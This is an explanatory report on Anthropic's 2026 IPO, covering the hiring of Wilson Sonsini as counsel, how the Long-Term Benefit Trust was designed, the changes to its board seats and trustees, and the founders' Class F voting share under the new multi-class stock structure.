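# Anthropic's hiring of Wilson Sonsini for its IPO, and what became of its public benefit status and trust control

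## The December 2025 reports that Anthropic had hired IPO lawyers

On 2 December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati to prepare an initial public offering (IPO). An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 with Wilson Sonsini as its counsel. Scripps News, in *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), called the IPO the biggest public stock offering ever.

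Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. By the time of the report it had about 2,300 staff, up from around 500 two years earlier, and revenue was running at nearly $10 billion a year, according to Garfinkle (2025), in *How Anthropic grew—and what the $183 billion giant faces next*. It was not making a profit. The company had told investors that it expected to spend $2.8 billion more cash than it took in during 2025, and to break even in 2028.

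Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit Delaware company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those its conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the trust), which has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. People who buy shares on an exchange mostly want the price to go up. Whether the PBC form and the trust can withstand pressure from such shareholders depends a good deal on documents that lawyers draft before the shares start trading, which is why this report covers the choice of law firm.

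### What the lawyers do before an IPO

When a private company has raised money many times, its charter (the certificate of incorporation, which sets the classes of shares and their votes) is full of terms that individual investors negotiated. To prepare for an IPO, the company's lawyers remove most of these terms, usually by arranging for the investors' preferred shares to convert into common stock, and draft the charter that will apply once the company is public. They also prepare the board, since stock exchanges require independent directors and an audit committee.

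Counsel also drafts much of the registration statement (Form S-1), together with management, the auditors and the banks. This is the disclosure document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before an IPO, and its main part is the prospectus. *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist*, a post of 9 December 2025, listed what Anthropic's would have to contain: three years of audited income and cash flow statements, contracts with related parties above $120,000, and a table of every holder of more than 5% of the stock, with voting power and special share classes. The SEC's staff read a draft, send comments and can object to omissions. Counsel answers the comments and revises the draft.

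None of this commits a company to selling shares. Michigan Public's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026) covered Anthropic's disclosure on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1. Even then, Anthropic said the step gave it "the option to go public".

Hiring lawyers is a separate step from hiring underwriters, the investment banks that canvass demand, advise on the price, buy the shares from the company and resell them to investors. Underwriters bring their own lawyers because they can be liable for misstatements in the prospectus. Bar & Bench's *Which law firms are advising on Anthropic's IPO?* reported that Anthropic's registration statement, made public on 26 October 2026, listed Wilson Sonsini as counsel to the company and Freshfields as counsel to the underwriters, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Pau and Muppidi's *OpenAI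 Selects Law Firms Cooley, Wachtell for IPO Prep* called the choice of counsel one of the first concrete steps towards a listing, one that usually precedes the appointment of banks. A company can easily turn back after this step, even staying private after its IPO lawyers have worked for a year, so the hiring showed that Anthropic wanted to be able to list but was weaker evidence that it would.

### What the Financial Times had, and from whom

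OODA Loop's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races OpenAI to go public* reproduces the opening paragraphs of the newspaper's article. The rest of the account comes through Reuters and the technology site The Decoder.

Two people with knowledge of the decision told the newspaper that Anthropic had picked Wilson Sonsini "in recent days". "Multiple people" described preliminary, informal talks with big investment banks about a possible IPO. The newspaper inferred that the company was not close to choosing underwriters. The Decoder's *Anthropic prepares for a potential IPO race with OpenAI* adds that one source described an internal checklist of changes Anthropic was working through before it could list. One source thought a 2026 listing was possible, but another warned that this was probably too optimistic.

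So the best-sourced part of the story was the name of the firm, and the weakest was the date, which nearly every follow-up repeated although one anonymous person contradicted another on it. (The optimist turned out to be right, with about six weeks of 2026 to spare.)

The newspaper also wrote that Anthropic was in talks for a private funding round that would value it at more than $300 billion. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported a $300 billion valuation as if the round had already closed, but the last round to close, in September, had valued the company at $183 billion. The American Bazaar cited a CNBC report of a valuation of about $350 billion after new investments from Microsoft and Nvidia.

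An early Reuters story in The Star, *Anthropic plans an IPO as early as 2026, FT reports* (2025), has the fullest version of Anthropic's reply. A spokesperson told the Financial Times that it was "fairly standard practice for companies operating at our scale and revenue level" to run themselves as if they were already publicly traded, and added, "We haven't made any decisions about when or even whether to go public". Two days after the first report, the company's chief communications officer, Sasha de Marigny, repeated the point in an on-stage interview in New York, which Axios ran as *Anthropic has no immediate plans to go public, comms chief says* (2025).

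Neither statement denies the hiring. The spokesperson answered a question about whether Anthropic had decided to list, and a company can truthfully say it has not decided while its lawyers are rewriting its charter. A company with "no immediate plans" could still list eleven months later. Edwards (2025), in *Anthropic considers IPO despite warnings that excess liquidity is blowing a bubble*, wrote that the company "denied it has made any such plans", which is stronger than what the spokesperson said. Edwards also cited his own unnamed source, who said that considering an IPO was routine for a company of Anthropic's size and that Anthropic had made no definitive decision.

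In early December, Anthropic's only on-record statement was that it had not decided on an IPO. The newspaper's reports of the hiring, the bank talks, the checklist and the date all came from unnamed sources, and Wilson Sonsini did not respond to Reuters. Later events supported the main points. The registration statement named the firm, though it could not show when Anthropic had hired it for the IPO. The account of the bank talks also fits, since almost four months later Bloomberg Law's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) still described the company's discussions with Wall Street as early.

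### A firm that already knew the company

Wilson Sonsini had advised Anthropic since 2022, according to The Decoder's summary, including on the commercial side of Amazon's investments. In December 2024, the firm announced that it had represented Anthropic in the commercial aspects of a deal in which Amazon invested another $4 billion, bringing its total to $8 billion, and became Anthropic's primary cloud and training partner. The lawyers on that deal were technology transactions attorneys, not the capital markets lawyers who handle an IPO. A later Reuters version of the story, Daily Sabah's *Anthropic explores IPO plans as it contends OpenAI*, mentioned only "a range of corporate matters". The firm's work on setting up the trust in 2023, which bears most on Anthropic's governance, appears in Bar & Bench's list from October 2026 but in none of these December accounts.

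The firm also had a long record with technology listings. Nusca (2025), in *Anthropic plows toward an IPO*, named Google, LinkedIn and Lyft among the IPOs it had worked on. All three went public with a class of shares that carried extra votes, which left founders or early holders with far more voting power than their share of the stock. Wilson Sonsini was used to selling a company's shares to the public without selling control, but doing this for trustees who own no stock was much less familiar work for any firm.

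### Why list, and why then

According to Reuters, an IPO would let Anthropic raise capital more efficiently and pay for bigger acquisitions with publicly traded stock. Listed shares help with acquisitions because the owner of a business can accept them and sell them the next day, whereas shares in a private company are hard to price and often hard to sell. Edwards added that it is difficult to keep going back to private investors for billions more when they see no "exit", or way to turn their holdings into cash.

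The Deep View's *Anthropic IPO wouldn't be for the money* quoted the newsletter writer Aakash Gupta, who argued that Anthropic did not need capital. He thought it needed more trust from large business customers, which a public company's disclosures might help it win. He may be right about disclosure, but his claim about capital is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had agreed to spend. In November it had committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud, as Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in it, and The American Bazaar put its planned data centres in Texas and New York at $50 billion. Anthropic had revenue of about $10 billion a year and no profit with which to cover that spending.

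The other reason was OpenAI, which Reuters had reported might file with regulators as early as the second half of 2026, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had said in November, however, that an IPO was not in its near-term plans. The American Bazaar quotes the Financial Times as reporting that Anthropic's investors hoped the company could "seize the initiative" from its rival by going public first. Several of the follow-up reports also pointed to Krishna Rao, whom Anthropic had hired as chief financial officer in 2024 and who had played a key role in Airbnb's IPO. Hajdari (2025), in *Anthropic considers IPO preparations as AI rivalry intensifies*, saw the law firm's hiring as a marked shift for a company that had until recently operated more like a research lab.

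Several warnings about a bubble came in the same week, which made the timing look awkward. On the day of the report, the Bank of England described US share valuations as "close to the most stretched they have been since the dotcom bubble" and singled out companies focused on AI. Edwards also cited Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of the Reserve Bank of India, who thought that plentiful credit and falling interest rates were building up risk, and Michael Burry, an investor known for having foreseen the 2008 crash, who compared the market to that of 2000. Edwards mentioned a speech by the head of the Bank for International Settlements too, but it was less clearly a warning about a bubble, since it dealt with hedge funds borrowing against government debt and, as Edwards noted, made no link to shares.

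Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among those voicing concern. On 3 December he told the New York Times's DealBook Summit that the industry faced a "real dilemma" because data centres take years to set up and nobody knows how fast the revenue to pay for them will grow. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reported that he suggested some competitors were taking on too much risk. According to the notes to the DealBook Summit's recording, *Anthropic Chief Executive Has A.I. Bubble 'Concerns'*, he called the problem a "cone of uncertainty", in which a company can lose by spending too little as well as too much.

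Fear of a bubble gave buyers a reason to hold back, but it was also a reason for Anthropic to be ready early. A company gives up less ownership for each dollar it raises when share prices are high, and a crash can shut the market to new listings for a long time. Scripps News reported that the fear remained when trading began the following November.

### What the coverage left out

Hardly anyone asked what a listing would mean for the trust or for Anthropic's duties as a PBC. Neither subject appears in the opening paragraphs of the Financial Times article, The Decoder's summary, the Reuters stories, or the three Fortune pieces by Nusca, Edwards and Garfinkle. Hajdari wrote that Anthropic was preparing its "corporate structure" for a listing, but gave the hiring of Rao as the example. Semafor mentioned safety, but only to report Amodei's argument that it attracts businesses, which want models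 they can understand and control.

The Deep View came closest to addressing who would control Anthropic. It said that it was hard at first to see how an IPO suited the AI company most concerned with safety, and that shares would go to investors "who care more about the stock price" than about the dangers of superintelligent AI. It also said that the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, would not have to cede control. But the founders did not hold control alone, because the trust, which the newsletter did not name, had the power to choose most of the board.

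The Christmas wishlist post did treat Anthropic's legal form as an open question, noting that the company was already a Delaware public benefit corporation and "could choose to retain that structure" if it went public. But it focused on disclosure, arguing that a company with such a mission ought to volunteer more information than the SEC requires. It did not address who could make Anthropic keep the form or give it up.

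By the following summer, the subject had reached the financial press. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), published the day after Anthropic disclosed its draft filing, included the company's PBC form. It called the form a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and warned that it could lead some investors to value the stock lower.

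## Wilson Sonsini's part in designing the Long-Term Benefit Trust

The best evidence of Wilson Sonsini's work on the trust is a post by two of its partners, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, and John Morley, a professor at Yale Law School. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance published the post, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, in October 2023. In it, the three wrote that they had "served as outside counsel for Anthropic in designing and drafting this arrangement". Noah Feldman and Seth Berman, affiliated with Harvard Law School and the firm Ethical Compass Advisors, had helped them and the company. Anthropic credited all five, and other Wilson Sonsini lawyers, when it announced the details of the trust in 2023.

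The lawyers represented the company, not the trust. This matters because the trustees are supposed to be independent of the company, and neither account names a lawyer who advised them, though they may have had one. For part of the drafting, there were probably no trustees yet. Anthropic had written a forerunner, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its Series A documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime the company improved the legal structure and looked for candidates. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. So it looks as though the company's lawyers wrote most of the terms and the trustees then accepted them.

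### Why the PBC form was not enough

Anthropic was already a PBC. The public benefit named in its charter was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. (The 2021 wording was vaguer, as Willison (2026) noted: "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".) This form lets directors weigh the public's interests against those of stockholders, but Anthropic argued that it gives them little incentive to do so. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock. A director who favours the public at the stockholders' expense can lose the seat, but the public cannot remove or sue a director who favours stockholders.

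The company based its case for changing this on externalities, the harms and benefits of a transaction to people who never agreed to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public has no contract with it and cannot charge it for harm. Anthropic thought AI might create externalities of unprecedented size, including threats to humanity as a whole, and that law and social norms had not adapted.

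The founders also believed that safety and profit usually go together, since a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. But Anthropic thought the two might conflict in extreme events, and it designed the trust for those cases. For example, the trust was meant to make sure that the company's leaders checked future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if a rival then got to market first. Anthropic expected it to leave everyday decisions and ordinary commercial strategy alone.

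### How the 2023 design worked

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, a form that Delaware law allows. Its trustees serve a stated purpose, whereas those of an ordinary trust hold property for beneficiaries, who can take them to court. The trust's purpose matches Anthropic's own, and the trustees must use their powers to see that the company strikes the balance its public benefit corporation form calls for. Five voting trustees make the decisions. A Delaware trust institution serves as an administrative trustee, with narrow powers meant to keep the trust under Delaware law and in Delaware courts.

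The trustees' power comes from the Class T shares, which Anthropic created when it closed its Series C funding round in 2023. The shares gave the trustees almost no financial claim on the company, but let them elect and remove one of the five directors, then two, then three, with each increase depending on how much time had passed or how much money Anthropic had raised. At the same time, the company created a board seat for its Series C and later investors to fill.

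Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The exact rule became known in June 2024, when the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman obtained the charter from the State of Delaware. As Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, and readers of the post worked out, the last step would come on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. The money came first, and the trust gained the right to its third seat in November 2024. (By October 2026 the trust had four of seven seats, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.)

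Anthropic phased in the trust's power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untried structure and thought young companies work best when few people have to agree. It expected its effects on outsiders to grow as it aged, which would increase the need for a check on the company.

Electing directors is a slow way to influence a company, and it does little good if the trustees learn of a big decision only after the board has made it. The trust therefore also had a right to advance notice of certain key actions, which Morley and colleagues described. Under the charter that Stein-Perlman obtained, Anthropic had to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before a transfer of stock carrying half or more of the votes. By 2026 the actions requiring notice also included transferring a sufficiently capable AI model, as loops found. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich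 mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as able to block important decisions, but in the 2023 accounts it had only a right to notice, not a veto. Trustees who disliked a plan had to act through the directors they had elected, so the notice was much more useful once those directors were a majority.

Trustees serve one-year terms, so their colleagues must regularly decide whether they should stay. The serving trustees choose every new trustee after the first five, much as the directors of a non-profit hospital do. Before appointing anyone, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but Morley and colleagues did not suggest that the trustees have to follow those views. The trustees must also consult the company on some other key matters.

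A separate agreement lets the trustees ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse on certain grounds, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding effort and expense that clearly outweigh the benefit to the trust. These exceptions are sensible, but the company invokes them, and it will usually know better than the trustees what it is holding back.

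A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue the trustees, so someone else must be able to enforce its terms. The trust agreement gave this right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who had owned a large enough share of the company for long enough. Morley and colleagues did not specify the share or the length of time. All the enforcers they listed have a financial interest in Anthropic's success, and none represents the public. Because the trustees' duty covers the company's pursuit of profit as well as its mission, a stockholder could at least argue that trustees who ignored profit had breached that duty.

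Stein-Perlman at first feared that stockholders could easily use enforcement to subvert the trust. He later relayed an unnamed independent person's opinion that such enforcement was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the trust's rules. He had not verified this, but it fits the post by Morley and colleagues, who cited Delaware's purpose trust statute as permitting the arrangement.

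### Three routes for changing the trust

The same amendment rules covered the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the trust and the company. The trustees and the stockholders could amend them by agreement. The trustees and the directors could do so too, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Morley and colleagues did not explain this cut-off. A likely reason is that the trustees would by then be choosing most of the people whose consent they needed.

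The third route was the override, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues called it "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees" that protects the stockholders' interests. Anthropic's announcement instead emphasized that the trust was an experiment and that few people get something like this right on the first try, although the company also wanted a structure that was hard to get around when the stakes were high. It expected to make most changes with the trustees' agreement and to use the override only when that failed.

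The required supermajority was to rise over time. Both accounts explained in similar terms that experience with the trust would reduce the need for changes, while more powerful AI would make it more important that the company could not back out. Neither the company nor its lawyers gave the percentages.

### The criticism that outsiders could not judge it

Without the percentages, nobody outside the company could tell how strong the trust was. Earlier in 2024, before he had the charter, Stein-Perlman pointed out in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to reach the supermajority easily. Even without a vote, trustees who knew that stockholders could strip them of their powers might avoid doing anything the stockholders disliked. He could not see how publishing the trust agreement would hurt Anthropic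 unless the terms were weak, so he took the secrecy as a sign that they were.

Stein-Perlman also complained that it was hard to find out what the trust was doing. It had been due to elect a director in autumn 2023, but its choice, Jay Kreps, was not announced until May 2024. Two of the first five trustees, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, left around this time, and the trust had not replaced either when Stein-Perlman wrote about it.

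The charter addressed part of the criticism. Stockholders could approve changes to the provisions on the trust by passing either the single test in the first row below or all three class votes beneath it. Both options became harder to meet in November 2025, a year after the trust gained its third seat.

| Stockholders voting | Approval needed before November 2025 | Approval needed from November 2025 |
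| --- | --- | --- |
| All voting stock together, leaving out Class T | 75% | 85% |
| Founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |

Stein-Perlman thought the bar was fairly low until November 2025. After that, it depended on who owned which shares, which he could not work out from public information, partly because only some Series C shares carried votes. Still, what he found worried him less than he had expected. He saw no major problems in the charter, although he stressed that he was not an expert, and later wrote that he tentatively considered the thresholds very reasonable.

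Changing the charter's provisions on the trust also required the votes of 75% of the directors. On a board of five that means four people, so once the trust had elected three directors, at least two of them would have to agree to weaken it. This strong protection is hard to reconcile with an override that is supposed to work without the trustees, since the trustees can remove those directors. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic's description referred to the trust agreement instead. In October 2026 loops came to a similar view after the charter was amended the month before, because the amended version had no provision for other stockholders to override the trust. If the override existed, it had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. A separate voting agreement that might have bound the trust in its choice of directors was also secret.

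Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, has argued for letting investors override the trust. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, described a paper that Fried wrote with Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there. Their cautionary example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights, against the directors' wishes. Fried argued that investors' power to end Anthropic's trust makes it workable, since trustees who expect a revolt will back off. He acknowledged that nobody had yet tested this.

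Fried and Stein-Perlman both expect trustees to hold back because they know stockholders can remove their powers. Fried counts this as an advantage because it protects investors and keeps trustees from causing a backlash that destroys their mission. Stein-Perlman took it to mean that the trust might fail in the cases it was built for, when safety costs stockholders a lot of money. But he did not say the trust should be as powerful as possible, and he allowed that some other group perhaps ought to have power over it. He objected to the secrecy, which neither protecting investors nor running an experiment does much to justify. Investors could have had the same protection under published terms, and outsiders can learn little from an experiment if they cannot see its design.

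Anthropic eventually published the trust agreement as one of the 33 exhibits to its registration statement of 26 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), almost exactly three years after the post by Morley and colleagues. By then Anthropic was preparing new share classes for the listing, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together would be able to overrule the trust.

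### The same firm in 2023 and 2026

Wilson Sonsini therefore began work on the IPO already knowing how the trust worked, including terms the public had never seen. This knowledge was useful because the lawyers preparing the listing had to fit the trust's rights into a new charter and explain them to investors.

It is less clear whether the same lawyers worked on both the trust and the IPO. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists seven Wilson Sonsini lawyers, but not Berger or Simmerman. Their absence is not evidence either way, because such a list shows who should receive copies of correspondence about the filing, and a firm can have many more lawyers working on an IPO. The two partners may well have advised on the trust again.

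Anthropic may have hired Wilson Sonsini for the IPO because its lawyers knew the trust, or simply because the firm had a long record of technology IPOs and had advised the company since 2022. The firm's work on both the trust and the IPO does not show which. A claim that Anthropic chose the firm to protect or weaken the trust would need evidence, such as a statement from someone involved in the decision.

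Wilson Sonsini's work in both 2023 and 2026 does not by itself show a conflict of interest. By the partners' own account, the firm represented the company in 2023, as it did in 2026, which is ordinary for a company's regular law firm. Its loyalties would be in question if it had represented the trustees in 2023 and then helped the company rewrite their powers in 2026. The trustees' own representation is more of a concern, because their interests could differ from the company's in both years, and neither the 2023 accounts nor the cover of the registration statement identifies a lawyer who acted for them.

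## From the hiring to the listing, December 2025 to November 2026

When the Financial Times reported the hiring, Anthropic's board had five members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi in the investors' seat, Jay Kreps, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. Sources disagree on how many of the five the trust had chosen, but two is the safest count. Anthropic introduced Hastings as the trust's appointee and later credited departing trustees with appointing both Hastings and Kreps.

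The conflict is over a third seat, which the trust had been free to fill since November 2024. If the trust had three of the five board seats and the investors had one, only one was left for the common stockholders, yet both Amodeis were directors. Stein-Perlman suggested that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei as a trust appointee, and Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the evidence in a forum post, came to agree. If they are right, the trust already had three of five directors when the IPO lawyers started work. But she is a co-founder and the company's president, not the kind of outside director that Anthropic created the trust to elect.

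### A short-lived majority

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on the final prospectus, dates the trust's right to elect four of seven directors to February 2026. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, joined the board on 13 February. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, followed on 14 April, according to *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (Buntz, 2026). When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced, "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board."

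Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan are only three of the trust's choices, so Anthropic must have been counting a fourth. Anthropic had not said that the trust chose Liddell, but loops inferred by elimination that it had. Kingston first thought so too, but later decided that the fourth was Daniela Amodei. A draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September supports loops's inference. It listed both Amodeis among the directors whom stockholders elect, so Liddell held one of the trust's seats unless Anthropic had rearranged the seats in the meantime.

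The trust's majority lasted less than six weeks. Kreps stepped down on 22 May. The reason, loops guesses, was a conflict of interest. The trust had still not replaced him by 7 October, which left six directors, three chosen by the trust and three by the stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter.

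So for at least four and a half months, the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board but did not hold that majority, and Dario Amodei had the casting vote. No report suggests that the board ever split along these lines, but Anthropic was preparing new voting rights for its founders during those months. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

### Changes among the trustees

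The trust's membership was also changing. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in economics, became a trustee in the summer. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) dates his arrival to June, and *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) dates it to July. He joined before Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August, since Anthropic named Cuéllar among his new colleagues. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

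Cuéllar's move left the trust with three trustees out of five. It also showed that trustees, who hold no Anthropic stock, can still have a financial interest in the company, because a trustee who might later want a job there has a reason to stay on good terms with its management. Nothing suggests that this influenced Cuéllar. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the trust pays its members hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and that trustees often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety.

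On 21 October, five days before the public filing, Kahn reported that Christopher Stubbs had joined the trust. Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence. One seat stayed empty, and the other trustees were Bernanke; Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank.

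Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of these four made a career in it. Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, thought the trust covered foreign policy and economic disruption better than the danger of losing control of AI systems, although Bernanke had endorsed a book warning of that danger. Mowshowitz concluded after the filing that the trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This could matter a great deal in the extreme events Anthropic designed the trust for, because the trustees would have to judge technical warnings that the company's own staff might dispute.

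### Extra votes for the founders

The draft registration statement that Anthropic (2026) submitted on 1 June was confidential, so the public learned about the new voting structure from leaks.

On 18 August Weinberg and Pau reported in The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic was preparing a class of stock with extra votes for Dario Amodei and the other co-founders. Two people familiar with the matter told them it would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Anthropic also planned to keep the trust and its right to elect most of the board. The reporters could not learn how many votes the founders would get and warned the plans could change.

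The founders needed special votes because they owned so little of the company. After years of fundraising, Dario Amodei had about 2%, according to a person close to Anthropic, and the seven co-founders had roughly equal stakes. Lichtenberg found in the later filing that each founder held about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares made up about 5% of the company. Those figures imply a smaller stake of about 1.4% for each founder, and about 10% for all seven together.

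Many technology founders keep control through shares that carry, say, ten votes each. Founders who held 10% of a company in such shares would have about 53% of the votes. But each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and after that their remaining ten-vote shares would give them only about 17%. A fixed percentage of the vote would not shrink as they gave shares away.

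In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to give the founders such control over most corporate matters. Palantir is a data company whose founders hold a special class of voting stock. Anthropic amended its charter the same month, but that amendment did not give the founders their votes. Its best-documented effect on the trust was to combine the 1,000 Class T shares into one on 17 September, without changing their power. The founders' share was to come immediately before the IPO closed, as loops expected.

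Reuters then saw a copy of the draft filing. Its report of 29 September, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, gave the figure of 50.1% and explained how the seven board seats would be filled. The trust would keep its four. Common stockholders had elected two of the other directors and holders of voting preferred stock one, but after the IPO the founders' share and the Class A shares would elect all three together. The investors would therefore no longer have a seat of their own, and the founders would have a majority of the votes for those seats.

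### The registration statement and its lawyers

Anthropic filed its registration statement publicly on 26 October, with Wilson Sonsini as its counsel and Freshfields acting for the underwriters. The same lawyers from both firms appear on the covers of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, and the third amendment, filed two weeks later, so neither side visibly changed its team before the sale.

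Besides the trust agreement, the exhibits to the October filing included an agreement among the founders and two irrevocable proxies, which gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the votes of two charities that own Anthropic stock, Rijo reported. Amodei gets no financial benefit from the charities' shares, and the charities cannot take their votes back.

The filing described five classes of common stock. Only Class A was for sale to the public.

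| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the founders and other stockholders | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
| F | The Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors; no part in the general vote | None |
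| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on a few matters, including the override | None |

Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Such sales spread the same 49.9% over more shares without changing the founders' percentage. Employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a competitor.

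Anthropic wrote on the cover of the registration statement that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors. The word "generally" may matter, since Zinner noted that one of the four Class T seats carries an additional approval requirement. The board has seven seats, so the trust needs all four for a majority, and a limit on any one of them could leave it without control.

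### How the founders decide

The Founder LLC casts its 50.1% as a block, as a majority of its members decides. The seven members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four of them can direct the whole block, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. The other three can still vote their own Class A shares the other way, but this cannot change the result if the four stay together.

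Benjamin Mann, who has been at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often listed as a co-founder, is not a member. When asked about this, the company said it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). The cofounder title does not give him a say in the Class F vote.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Founder LLC's Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A vote. For example, if Class A holders vote 70% for a proposal and 30% against, the proposal gets 70% of the general vote. The Class A holders, who include the founders, would in effect make the decision. Deadlock should be rare, because when seven people vote yes or no, one side always has at least four votes. A deadlock would require an abstention, a departure that leaves an even number, or a choice among more than two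 options.

The Class F share has no fixed expiry date. It ends once the LLC has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. With three left, the share would still carry 50.1% of the general vote, and two of them could direct it if the majority rule still applied.

Mowshowitz expected the founders to "largely run Anthropic indefinitely" through this share, and the trust to run the company once enough founders had left. However, when the Class F share ends, the general vote passes to the Class A holders, who could elect three directors that neither the founders nor the trustees had chosen. The trust's four directors could still outvote those three.

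### What a tenth of the public shares buys

A pension fund that owns 10% of all Class A shares would have 4.99% of the general vote, because Class A as a whole has 49.9%. If the fund tried to replace a director whom the founders support, it would lose to the Founder LLC by 49.9% to 50.1% even if every other Class A holder voted with it. In practice, it would lose by more, because the founders also own Class A shares and would probably vote them with the LLC.

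The fund has more voting power if the founders deadlock, because the Class F votes then split in the same proportions as Class A. That adds 5.01 percentage points to the fund's share of the vote, bringing it to exactly 10%. But the general vote fills only three of the seven board seats. Even if the fund won all three, only the trust could elect or remove the other four directors.

By Zinner's reading of the prospectus, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google held 13.4%, before counting the extra shares that the underwriters later bought. Those holdings are Class N shares, which give neither company a general vote.

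Founder control of this kind is fairly common. Lichtenberg cited figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 US technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The trust set Anthropic apart, because founders with most of the general vote usually choose the whole board.

### A "controlled company"

Anthropic told investors that it is a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, the exchange where its shares trade. Nasdaq defines this as a company in which one person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for electing directors. Such a company does not need a majority-independent board. It can also let executives sit on the committees that set executive pay and nominate directors, which Nasdaq otherwise reserves for independent directors. It still needs an independent audit committee.

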